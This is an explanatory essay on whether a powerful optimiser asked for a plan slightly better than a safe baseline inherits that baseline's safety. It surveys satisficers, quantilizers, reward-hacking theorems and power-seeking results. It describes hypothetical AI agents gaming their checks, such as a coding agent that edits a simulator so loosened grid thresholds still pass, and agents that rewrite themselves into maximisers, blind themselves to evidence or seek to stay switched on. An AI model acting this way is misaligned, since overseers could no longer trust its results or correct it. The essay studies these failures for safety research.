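# Whether a powerful optimiser can safely answer a weak request for a plan

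## What is a weak request, and what would make the answer safe?

A weak request asks a powerful search process for a plan only slightly better than one that people already use and consider acceptably safe. AI safety researchers are interested in such requests because a very capable system may find plans that nobody foresaw, and asking it for less seems like a simple way to limit the danger.

A hospital's waiting list shrinks by 100 names a month under its present routine, and the managers ask a planning system for a plan that would shrink it by 105. A competent administrator could probably find the extra five with a Saturday clinic or a better rota. But when the planner can compare billions of options, it takes an argument to show that a plan only slightly better than a safe routine is nearly as safe. Few people would question this if the planner were human.

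Such a planner is an optimiser, a process that searches many options and returns one that scores well on a given measure. A plan is a course of action, or a written recipe for one, that someone could carry out. The baseline is the plan, policy or human practice already in use. The optimiser works from a proxy, a measure that stands in for what people want. Here the proxy is the number of names that leave the list. The intended value of a plan is how good it is by the standards of the people who asked, including any they forgot to state. Here the managers want patients treated. A plan that deletes everyone who misses one phone call scores well on the proxy but leaves patients untreated. This is a hidden cost, a harm that the proxy does not measure.

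English hospitals show how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a waiting list shrank because patients were treated or because their names were removed. The National Health Service pays hospitals for "validation", which means checking the list and removing people who no longer need treatment. Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* reports a claim by The Times that these removals alone cut the list by 86,000 in a month when hospitals carried out 10% fewer operations. The government rejected the claim. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annex Waiting Lists and Unreported Removals* (2026), validation payments came to about £32.5 million in 2025-26, and no published figures split the reduction between completed treatment and administrative removal. A planner scored on the length of the list could also shorten it in either way.

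*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a similar gap in a hypothetical software example. A utility company gives a very capable coding agent control of the code that runs its power grid. The baseline is the grid as people manage it today. The proxy is the number of outages, together with whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which sensors trigger when a reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid then has fewer outages but a higher risk of a catastrophic blackout.

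The obvious remedy is to write a better measure, but much of the appeal of weak requests is that they might make a perfect one unnecessary. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article in an online reference work with many entries on AI alignment, says that explaining to a system how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects is difficult, but might be simpler than describing everything people value. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about human preferences an objective must carry if a sufficiently capable agent is to maximise it without catastrophe. For the coding agent, specifying a single outcome (the whole future record of prompts, data and logs) might take terabytes, and the designers would have to specify perhaps millions or billions of outcomes, since any one will probably prove unattainable. The theorem assumes that the value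 of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, which makes the problem harder than it is in real life. Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of outcomes to specify stays prohibitive even in a second version of the theorem, which lets outcomes fall into groups that share a value.

A commenter on the Arbital article objected that a limited request does not remove the need for knowledge of human values, because an order such as "do no harm" already requires good predictions of what the user would count as harm. In *Safe plan identification and verification*, Yudkowsky (2016) lists what even one task would require: people would have to convey enough for the system to recognise outcomes in which it has done the task and to find an acceptable route there without bad side effects, and the user would need some way to confirm that the plan is all right.

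### The request, written out

Write U(p) for the proxy score of a plan p, b for the baseline, and d for a small positive number. The weak request is then:

return any plan p such that U(p) ≥ U(b) + d.

The plans that meet this condition make up the acceptable set. For the hospital, U(b) is 100 and d is 5, so the set contains every plan that takes at least 105 names off the list, including one that takes off 50,000. The condition sets a minimum but no maximum. It also doesn't include a selection rule, which is a way of picking one plan from the set. Because the request is for "any" plan in the set, whoever builds the optimiser makes that choice.

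Let the intended value of a plan p be V(p) = U(p) − C(p), where U(p) is the proxy and C(p) is the hidden cost in the same units. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses this split with the sign reversed, so that performance is an explicit reward plus an implicit reward that the designer left unstated. The baseline is a set of human demonstrations, and the implicit reward averaged over them must be no lower than −k, for some number k. In other words, a teacher may leave things out of the instructions so long as the demonstrations show them. A baseline is then "acceptably safe" if its hidden cost averages at most k.

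*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) contains the closest formal precedent for the request itself. It describes an agent with a fallback policy, which could be as simple as doing nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which the designers do not fully trust. The suggester must supply an action and a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent takes the action if the proof checks out and otherwise follows the fallback. This is the weak request with d set to zero and a proof attached. If the proof system proves only true statements, even a malicious suggester cannot push the agent's expected utility below the fallback's. The guarantee covers only the formal score, so if a hospital used U as the score, the proof would only be about names on a list.

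### Small demands and strong searches

"Weak" can describe either the demand, d, or the optimisation pressure. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the search selects for the proxy, for example how many candidates it compares before it answers. Suppose about one in five of the managers' own ideas would reach 105. Someone picking from those ideas at random would need about five tries, on average, to find one that passes. A system that compares a billion plans and returns the top scorer meets the same demand, but with far more optimisation pressure than it needed.

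Marklund and colleagues give the pressure a symbol of its own. Their limited agent picks a probability distribution P over policies so as to make

λ × (expected proxy score under P) − KL(P‖P₀)

as large as possible. P₀ is a starting distribution, and KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another on average. With λ near zero the agent stays close to P₀. As λ grows, it moves nearly all the probability onto the top-scoring policies. No threshold appears anywhere in the formula, so turning λ up or down leaves d alone, and lowering d does nothing to λ.

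A system can also put great effort into a small goal. Alignment Forum's *Mild optimization* gives the example of painting one car pink. A system that ranks plans by their chance of success will put a plan with a 0.9999 chance above one with a 0.999 chance, and will keep looking for a better one. The small size of the task doesn't limit what the system may do to make success more certain.

The hard case is a weak request made to a powerful optimiser. In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines an idealised optimiser that is easy to reason about, a magic box called Opt. It takes any program U that assigns a number to each string of n bits and returns the string with the highest number, using only n times the computation needed to evaluate U once. Brute force would need 2ⁿ evaluations. For a plan that takes 1,000 bits to write down, Opt uses the computation of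 1,000 evaluations instead of roughly 10³⁰¹. Two calls to Opt are enough to build a crude but dangerous agent. One finds a program that predicts the data from a set of sensors, including a reward signal, and the other finds a policy that earns high reward against those predictions. Christiano notes that, given a long time horizon, such an agent may acquire influence to secure its reward. He asks whether people could use the same box to build an equally capable agent that stays responsive to their instructions, and leaves the question open.

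Opt is useful here because it has no habits, laziness or common sense, so anything that makes its answer safe must be in the function it receives. Opt cannot take the weak request as worded. If the function assigns 1 to every plan over the threshold and 0 to the rest, all the acceptable plans tie for first place, and the definition of Opt does not determine which one it returns.

### Four readings

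An engineer who has to turn the request into a program can read it in at least four ways.

The most literal way to answer a weak request is to examine plans one at a time and accept the first that clears the threshold. An agent that does this is called a satisficer, from Herbert Simon's blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) points out that a threshold turns an optimisation problem into the yes-or-no question of whether any option exceeds it, and that the difficulty then depends on the proportion of options that are satisfactory, not the total number. The order of the search determines which plan the agent returns.

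Another reading of the request caps the score at U(b) + d. The optimiser then maximises the expected value of min(U, U(b) + d), so 105 names and 50,000 names count the same. Any chance of falling short of the cap still lowers the expected score, so the optimiser selects for plans that make shortfalls rare and small.

The optimiser may instead maximise the probability of reaching the threshold. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "Sorcerer's Apprentice", which must fill a cauldron and scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. The broomstick can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras might be faulty. One more bucket always raises the probability a little, so it keeps adding water and the workshop floods. With an all-or-nothing score like this, capping the score has the same effect as maximising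 the probability, but the two differ when a near miss earns partial credit.

On the remaining reading, answering a weak request means drawing plans at random from the baseline, the plans the managers themselves would propose, and keeping one that passes. A quantilizer is similar, but it picks at random from the top fraction of those proposals, as ranked by the proxy.

To illustrate how far the answers can diverge, suppose that only three of the hospital managers' proposed plans have an expected score above 105.

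| Plan | Names off the list | Expected score | Expected capped score | Chance of reaching 105 | Share of managers' proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a Saturday clinic | 110 (90%) or 100 (10%) | 109 | 104.5 | 90% | 20% |
| Delete patients who miss one call | 400 (99%) or 104 (1%) | 397 | 104.99 | 99% | 1% |
| Redefine "waiting" in the software | 500 (99.9%) or 0 if auditors reverse it (0.1%) | 499.5 | 104.9 | 99.9% | 0.01% |

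The proxy and the demand are the same in each case, but the way a plan is chosen affects the result. Maximising the capped score returns the deletions. Maximising the chance of success returns the software change, because a rare total failure counts no worse than missing the target by one name. Sampling from the managers returns the Saturday clinic about 95% of the time and the software change about once in 2,100. Accepting the first plan that passes the threshold could return any of the three. Sampling favours the clinic because managers tend to think of clinics, not because it detects anything wrong with the other plans.

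The 2024 paper *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* describes another selection rule. Its agents aim to bring an expected total inside a target set, then use separate performance and safety criteria to choose among the policies that do so. These criteria settle the choice that a request for "any" plan leaves open, but someone has to write the safety criteria.

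### Two standards of safety

By one standard, an answer is safe if it makes disaster no more than some stated multiple of times as likely as the baseline does. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar bound for expected cost. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of a distribution of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the distribution itself; for the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. Because the bound is relative, the risk it allows depends on the baseline. Ten times a one-in-a-million risk is one in 100,000, which many people would accept, but ten times a one-in-fifty risk is one in five.

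The other standard asks that the plan be no worse than the baseline in intended value (V(p) ≥ V(b)). The machine learning field of safe policy improvement is built on a condition of this form. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) counts a policy as safe if it is guaranteed to perform better than the baseline policy. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) requires this only with high probability. Its method adopts a new policy only with a certificate that it beats the baseline, and uses the baseline wherever the learning algorithm abstains. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. These methods deal with uncertainty about how a policy will score, but they treat the score itself as correct, so they meet the standard for V only where U and V agree.

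Where the two differ, the split into proxy score and hidden cost turns the condition into

C(p) − C(b) ≤ U(p) − U(b).

The extra hidden harm must not exceed the gain on the proxy. A plan that only just meets the request gains d, so the hospital's plan may do at most five names' worth of extra hidden harm.

A plan can pass either standard and fail the other. Suppose a disaster would offset a gain of 10,000 names, and the baseline carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each month. A plan that gains five names but raises that chance to one in 10,000 has an expected loss of about one name from the added risk. It comes out about four names ahead on intended value, even though it makes disaster 100 times as likely. A plan that treats slightly fewer patients at unchanged risk passes the standard for risk but fails the one for intended value.

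Checking whether a plan meets either standard is a separate problem, and a strong search could help with it. Christiano observes that Opt can be used to look for an input on which a given policy behaves badly. Buck, a commenter on the post, concluded that if the search finds such an input, we should not run the policy. The search requires a program that can recognise bad behaviour. Another commenter, Ofer, doubted that people could write one, but Christiano hoped to get most of it from Opt itself.

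## Does a plan that beats a safe baseline inherit its safety?

Meeting the threshold does not by itself make a plan safe, even if the baseline is perfectly safe, because the request requires only a minimum proxy score. A plan can reach that score whatever hidden harm it does, and because the request sets no maximum, even the most extreme plan the optimiser can find is acceptable.

Suppose a hospital's present schedule is safe and gives a recorded wait of 40 days, and the managers ask for a plan that gives 38 days or less. Suppose 10,000 plans meet the request, and 10 of them falsify records or drop patients from the list. If the planner picks one of the 10,000 at random, it has a 0.1% chance of choosing a harmful plan. If it picks the plan with the lowest recorded wait, it is certain to choose a harmful one, because falsified records can show a wait of zero and no honest schedule can match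 that. If it draws 100 of the plans at random and keeps the one with the lowest recorded wait, the chance of a harmful plan is about 10%, and with 1,000 draws it is about 63%.

Now suppose the managers ask for 5 days. Nearly all the honest plans drop out because the hospital has limited surgeons and operating theatres. Twelve plans remain, and 10 of them are harmful, so a random pick does harm 83% of the time. A weaker request therefore makes a random pick much safer, but it doesn't help when the planner returns the plan with the lowest recorded wait, since that plan is harmful whether the managers ask for 38 days or 5.

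Real hospitals have recorded waits of zero in this way. According to Government Executive's *Inspector General Confirms Vets Waited 115 Days for Care in Phoenix* (2014), investigators found that 226 sampled patients at veterans' facilities in Phoenix, Arizona, had waited an average of 115 days for a first primary care appointment, but Phoenix had reported 24. The recommended wait was 14 days, and recorded waits affected staff bonuses and raises. Some schedulers replaced the date a patient had asked for with the next available date, which made the recorded wait zero. UPI (2014) reported that the hospital also kept 1,700 veterans on an unofficial list, so their waits did not count. In VA OIG (2017), another investigation by the veterans' department's inspector general, an employee said a supervisor had told her to enter dates this way or face discipline.

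True waits in Phoenix were 115 days, so few honest schedules could have met a 14-day target. That makes the target much more like the request for 5 days than the request for 38. Phoenix is good evidence that people find the harmful plans when the demand is severe, but weaker evidence about modest demands.

England's payments for checking waiting lists look more like a weak request, because they reward an improvement on a baseline. According to ministers' answers in the annex from the Office for Statistics Regulation, the payment is £33 for each additional "clock stop" (the recorded end of a patient's wait) above an agreed baseline. Between April and November 2025, about 2.07 million of 14.46 million removals from the list were "unreported", meaning they had no matching record of a completed pathway. Many of these were legitimate. NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) cites patients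 who miss their first appointment and hospitals that cannot accept a referral for clinical reasons. Because the reasons for each removal are not published, outsiders cannot tell how many were mistakes. National guidance adds conditions that the payment formula lacks. A clinician must agree before a hospital sends a patient back to the referring doctor, and the patient and their GP must get a letter. These conditions restrict how a hospital may reach the target, which a threshold cannot do.

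### The missing selection rule

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers' undefined behaviour* (2015) argues that the definition of a satisficer doesn't say what doing the "minimum" means, though people tend to imagine that a satisficer does the minimum required. Armstrong's example is an agent that values paperclips and accepts any option with an expected utility of at least 0.5. In one minute it will be able to press a button that makes a single paperclip, which would be enough. It could wait and press the button. It could also turn itself into an agent that makes as many paperclips as possible, since that agent would press the button too. Or it could send out a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. All of these options meet the threshold, so the agent's behaviour is undefined until someone specifies a rule for choosing among them.

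The threshold gives little information about which acceptable plan a satisficer will return, so a satisficer's choice is harder to predict than a maximiser's. Someone who knows the task and how plans are scored can work out at least some features of the top-scoring plan. To predict the satisficer's plan, they also need to know how the program searches.

Acting takes time and effort for any real agent, so it may well press the button because that is the least trouble. It would then be choosing its plan by least effort, which is not always a safe rule. For example, changing a date in a hospital's records takes a few seconds, while opening a new clinic takes months.

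Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about people. Satisficing consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its consequences are good enough, even if they are not the best available. Joe Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023) recounts a counterexample from Tim Mulgan. A trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. You can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander so that he falls in front of it. Shooting him achieves about 90% of the possible good, so if 90% is good enough, the theory permits the murder.

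Richard Yetter Chappell tried to repair the theory by adding a condition about effort. People must do at least as much good as they could with some required amount of effort, and if they put in more, they must do as much good as that effort allows. This rules out shooting Bob when pushing the sandbag is equally hard. Slater answers that the theory permits the shooting again if it is slightly easier. The same problem arises for a planner that breaks ties by effort. The analogy is limited, though, because a moral theory fails if it permits murder, whereas an acceptable set can contain terrible plans and do no damage if the selection rule avoids them.

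Six days after the first post, Armstrong's *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) listed properties that such a rule might require. The agent would not have large impacts for small gains in utility. It would not effectively help a maximiser of the same utility, or effectively resist an agent trying to minimise that utility. Its existence would make little difference to agents with other goals. All of these properties restrict something other than the score. Armstrong noted that limiting impact depends on being able to measure it. In the hospital example, the measure would have to count deleting hundreds of patients as a large impact, but not opening a Saturday clinic.

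### Harm that nobody chose

The 0.1% figure holds only if nothing steers the choice towards the harmful plans. An optimiser with aims of its own might deliberately pick one of them, since the request leaves it free to do so. The plan might even lead to a "siren world", a future that looks irresistible on inspection but hides something terrible.

The figure is also based on only 10 plans being harmful, which may be far too low if we count harm by omission. Suppose that under the current schedule a clerk phones every patient who misses an appointment, but nobody has written this down. If 3,000 of the 10,000 acceptable plans give the clerk other work, a random pick ends the phone calls 30% of the time. These plans leave out something that made the current schedule safe, even though none of them falsifies anything.

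*Changes to an optimised thing make it worse* gives a reason to expect losses like this. In its example, an owner repairs a slightly slow watch by replacing a gear, removing a spring and sanding an uneven disk into a neat circle. But the spring had corrected for heat, and the disk's odd shape had matched the planet's elliptical orbit. Most unplanned changes to something already near its best will make it worse. The argument is strong for a watch or a routine that staff have refined over decades, but weaker for a schedule that nobody ever tuned, where an unplanned side effect might just as easily be an improvement.

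The English health service may have an example of this kind of omission, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* describes a booking system that puts some referrals on a separate list when no appointment is available. The software automatically removes them after 180 days without action. Hospitals are supposed to include these referrals in their official figures but do not always do so. Nuffield Trust says some of them may amount to an additional, uncounted waiting list.

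The main dispute in the comments on Simon Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) was over how common such omissions are. Fischer wants to get useful answers from a powerful but untrusted optimiser, and assumes that dangerous answers are a tiny share of the acceptable ones. He argues that an answer is dangerous only if something selected it for a goal that differs from the user's.

The writer gwern objected that omissions are, if anything, the larger threat. Security takes deliberate work, so a plan that does exactly what the user asked can be unsafe because it leaves out an ordinary precaution. Drawing plans at random won't help if most of them leave it out, and inspecting them for suspicious steps won't reveal the omission. Another commenter compared this to giving James Watt a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity.

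Fischer mostly accepted the distinction but thought that removing deliberate selection would still be extremely useful. People would then have to guard only against accidents and other people, which he thought much easier than guarding against a superintelligent adversary. He also limited the proposal to goals that are not too ambitious, because a large share of the acceptable plans for very ambitious ones might use dangerous means. gwern answered that where unsafe options are already common, even a little malicious selection can greatly increase the number of failures. A third commenter doubted that dangerous answers would be rare for any task big enough to change the world's course, but thought the approach seemed very useful for smaller tasks.

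Fischer's position seems stronger for a small change to a familiar routine. Hospital staff know the usual precautions and will often take them even when a plan doesn't mention them. gwern's objection is stronger when the plan involves something nobody has done before, because then nobody knows which precautions are missing.

### When safety does carry over

A plan that beats the baseline is sure to be better if the proxy captures everything that matters, which is a demanding condition. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy "unhackable" if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to their true value. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is not, because it gives a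 clean attic 1 and a clean bedroom and kitchen 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use any policy, including ones that involve chance, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true value does, apart from trivial cases where one of the two scores never varies. The proof is simplest when the robot may toss a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow. Suppose the proxy and the true value agree on which policy is best and which is worst. By weighting a coin that chooses between these two, the robot can get any average score between theirs. Now suppose another policy scores the same as a 60% chance of the best policy on the proxy, but the same as only a 40% chance on true value. A fair coin scores lower than this policy on the proxy and higher on true value, so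 the two measures rank them in opposite orders. To rule out such disagreements, the two percentages must match for every policy.

The theorem also holds for the set of policies whose proxy score is within some fixed distance of the maximum, so the disagreements are not confined to bad policies. If the threshold of a weak request is below the maximum, the acceptable policies form such a set. Unless the proxy ranks them perfectly, some acceptable policy is worse than another that scores lower.

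Two caveats apply here. First, Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite list of policies, such as the hospital's 10,000 plans, has an unhackable proxy that isn't a perfect copy of the true ranking, although their proof constructs it from the true values, which the hospital doesn't have. Second, even if the proxy and the true ranking disagree somewhere, the optimiser may not find that disagreement, and the worse policy may be no worse than the baseline.

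*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a baseline policy. It occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy has a lower true value than the baseline, even though the proxy and the true value are correlated across the baseline's own behaviour. In a traffic simulator, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained a few autonomous cars to raise the average speed, those cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. On commute time, the result was about 25 times worse than the baseline. True value also fell below the baseline in the other four settings they tested, including simulations of a pandemic and of insulin treatment. Strong optimisation produced these policies, but the one that blocks the ramps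 would also satisfy a request for an average speed slightly above the baseline's.

A proxy can meet this standard without being perfect. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that even the policy that maximises its repaired proxy has a true value at least as high as that of the reference policy, which is the baseline here.

If the proxy leaves out something important, a plan picked at random from the acceptable set is still probably safe when harmful plans are rare in that set, as in the hospital's 0.1% case. This depends on a modest demand, as the request for 5 days showed, and on how we count plans. Suppose each of the 10 harmful schedules comes in 1,000 versions that differ only in which dates the clerks change. Then there are 10,000 harmful plans and 9,990 honest ones, and a random pick does harm about half the time, even though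 only the list of plans has changed.

Safety also carries over, up to a known factor, if no plan becomes much more likely than it was under the baseline. Suppose the managers would propose a harmful plan once in 10,000 times, and the selection rule makes no plan more than 10 times as likely as it was with them. The total probability of the harmful plans is then at most one in 1,000. This holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or how many versions of each there are. MIRI described a limit of this type for quantilizers. Returning the plan with the lowest recorded wait breaks the condition, because a plan that the managers would have proposed once in 10,000 times becomes certain.

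This condition also deals with many omissions. The baseline's record would already show the harm if the managers often forgot to arrange the phone calls. If they rarely forget, a rule that stays close to their proposals will rarely leave out the calls either.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related result about averages. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true value under the baseline, and let g be a new policy's gain on the proxy. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new policy departs from the baseline that gives extra weight to large increases in probability. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the baseline,

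true gain ≥ (1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The right-hand side is positive only if χ² is less than g²/(1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.8, this limit is about 0.69 for a gain of half a standard deviation and about 0.028 for a gain of a tenth. A weak request therefore gets this guarantee only if the new policy stays very close to the baseline. This is possible because a small gain doesn't require a large departure, but nothing keeps a planner that is free to return any acceptable plan that close.

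The divergence has to compare the situations that the two policies lead to, as well as their choices at each step. In the insulin simulation, one policy chose doses much like the baseline's but was slightly more likely to give a little less insulin, because the proxy put weight on its cost. These small differences added up, and the patients' glucose levels were typically far outside the healthy range.

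## Does telling an optimiser to stop at "good enough" keep it from extremes?

A threshold permits extreme plans, but a satisficer might still avoid them in practice because it can stop searching once it finds a plan that passes. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that this advantage disappears if the satisficer can rewrite its own program.

Armstrong's example is a satisficer that scores one point per paperclip and is content with an expected score of 9. A 90% chance of having made ten paperclips is enough, so it has no need to turn the universe into paperclips. But for any score U,

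E(U | some agent maximises U) ≥ E(U | some agent satisfices U).

E is the expected value, given the condition after the bar. The inequality holds because a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected score, while an otherwise identical satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish the maximiser for being one.) So a satisficer that has a plan for meeting its target could also meet it by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the planning to the maximiser. This is easier when the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong concludes that without very well-programmed rules against this, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

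The inequality shows that the satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, not that it will become one. One commenter asked whether a satisficer that already expected to reach its target would be satisfied to stay as it was. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser meets the target, but staying a satisficer might not.

Another commenter, BruceyB, described a case where a "good enough" target doesn't keep an optimiser from maximising. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer, Sally can't refuse the 9, because they meet her target. Her expected score before the toss is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally rewrites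 herself as a maximiser before the toss.

She could take the less drastic step of binding herself only to refuse the first prize. Other commenters pointed out that a satisficer built to choose whole strategies rather than single moves would refuse the 9 without any rewriting. Armstrong concluded that such an agent would already behave as a maximiser. But it would still differ from a maximiser when several strategies are good enough, because it could use its own rule to choose among them.

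The example also depends on a demanding target. Nine is the highest expected score possible in this game, so only a maximiser's strategy reaches it. With a target of 8.5, Sally could stay as she is. A weak request is meant to set a target well below the maximum, so the game show is a poor guide to it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) provides similar evidence from a learning agent that tries neglected actions until one meets its target, then settles on it. When the target is too high, the agent never settles.

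A satisficer with a modest target might still build a maximiser. In the hospital, a plan to install a second program that takes as many names as possible off the list would easily pass a threshold of 105. One commenter noted that such a program may keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has what it needs. Another thought a satisficer might avoid grand schemes because they provoke opposition, while people tend to grant modest demands. But this gives the satisficer a reason for restraint only as long as the opposition could win.

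### Capping the score

Some of the disagreement in the comments came from two similar-looking formulas for "good enough". One caps the expected score, min(E[U], 9), while the other caps each outcome's score before averaging, E[min(U, 9)].

A commenter used a gamble to show the difference between capping an agent's expected score at 9 and capping the score of each outcome at 9. The gamble has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise produces none. Its expected score is 10, so an agent that caps the expected score values it at 9, the maximum, and will take it. An agent that caps each outcome values the jackpot at 9 and the gamble at only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it makes nine paperclips instead. It also has no reason to become a maximiser of U, the uncapped score, since a maximiser would take the gamble. Armstrong replied to a similar proposal that this kind of agent is already a maximiser,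 but of a bounded score. He and the other commenter agreed that the remaining question was one of terminology.

Even if the score for each outcome is capped, the agent always has a reason to keep checking its work. Suppose its plan scores the maximum of 9 if it succeeds and zero if it fails. If the probability of failure is ε, the expected score is 9 × (1 − ε), which rises whenever ε falls. Armstrong describes such an agent as obsessively counting the paperclips it already has.

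When the chance of failure is ε, more checking can gain the agent at most 9ε, so even a small penalty for effort would eventually stop it. With a penalty of a thousandth of a paperclip per check, the agent would stop once the chance of failure fell to about one in 9,000. But the agent also needs a penalty for harm, because locking everyone else out of the building protects the paperclips better than another recount and may take less effort.

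### Aiming for a range

In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong described agents that try to keep their expected utility, E(U), between a floor and a ceiling, so an expected score above the ceiling counts as a failure.

His example has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and an agent whose expected score must fall between 4 and 6. Chance removes one action, and the agent chooses between the other two. If it must fix its choices in advance, it has eight possible policies, because there are three possible pairs with two options each. One policy takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, for an average of (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5. The policy that makes the opposite choice in every pair also averages 5. Each of the other six differs from one of these in a single choice, which moves the average out of the range by changing it by 5/3 or 10/3. Only the two circular policies meet the requirement,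 and no maximiser would follow either, because a maximiser ranks the actions consistently. A maximiser of U would average about 8.3, which is above the range.

If a plan is good enough for an ordinary satisficer, raising its expected score can never make it unacceptable. Armstrong gives this as the reason satisficers can become maximisers while agents with a ceiling generally don't.

Setting a range for the expected score also removes the agent's incentive to keep seeking more certainty. A commenter worried that the agent would gather resources without limit to become 99.999% rather than 99.9% sure of staying in the range. Armstrong replied that a policy with a 90% chance of scoring 1 and a 10% chance of scoring 0 has an expected score of 0.9, which is inside a range of 0.8 to 1. Doubts about faulty sensors might lower the expected score to 0.89, which is still inside the range.

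Armstrong did not think this made the agent much safer, because the agent can mix an extreme policy with a useless one. The hospital's software change, which redefines "waiting", has an expected score of 499.5 names. A planner that had to hit an expected 105 could make that change with probability 21% and otherwise remove nobody. If it otherwise followed the present routine, which removes 100 names a month, it would need to make the change with a probability of only about 1.25%. That is less often than a maximiser, which makes the change every time, but still 125 times as often as the managers would propose it.

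The agent might also manipulate its own beliefs. If it needs its confidence in a claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video would show whether the claim is true, it has a reason not to watch the video. Armstrong found a similar problem in 2011, when he considered requiring a satisficer never to let its expected score fall below the target. He concluded that once such an agent reached the target, it would blind itself or switch itself off so that no new evidence could lower its expected score.

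### More outcomes on one side

The hospital planner that picked at random from 10,000 acceptable plans was fairly safe because only 10 of them were harmful. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason why dangerous options may be more common than that. An agent with more power can bring about more outcomes, so many of the outcomes that would satisfy it may require power.

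They describe a way of making decisions as a function p(X | θ), the probability that the agent brings about one of the outcomes in the set X when its setting is θ. The setting might be a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Take two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of the numbers turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. It is retargetable n times over if there are n such rearrangements and they always lead to different settings. The theorem is that if we list all the rearrangements of any setting, then

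number that favour B over A ≥ n × number that favour A over B.

The proof works by counting settings. Each setting that favours A leads to n settings that favour B, and no two settings that favour A lead to the same one, so at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. We can assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in every possible order, and compare a maximiser with a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

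| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Maximiser | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survives | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survives | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survives | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survives | 100% |

The maximiser chooses death in two rows and survival in four. For each row where it chooses death, swapping death's value with the cherry's gives one row where Pac-Man lives, and swapping it with the apple's gives another, so n is 2. For the satisficer, survival is more likely than death in two rows and equally likely in four, so death is never more likely.

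Averaged over the six rows, both agents survive two-thirds of the time. So would an agent that ignored the utilities and picked one of the three outcomes at random. Lowering the threshold changes which settings lead to death, but not how many do, because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to be alive. If one side had 500 times as many outcomes as the other, a maximiser would prefer the larger side under at least 500 times as many rearrangements as the smaller side. Turner and Tadepalli are concerned that, for a capable agent in the real world, the larger side would be the one where it stays switched on and gains control over the future. This is a version of instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek the same means.

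They prove that the tendency holds for any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. Examples include a satisficer that picks at random from the outcomes above its threshold and an agent that seeks the worst outcome. The result also covers a quantilizer if its base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. A quantilizer that draws on the hospital managers' proposals doesn't meet that condition, because managers propose Saturday clinics far more often than seizures of power.

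The theorem is about agents that pick an outcome and are competent enough to bring it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. Similarly, most random sequences of actions in a hospital would achieve nothing.

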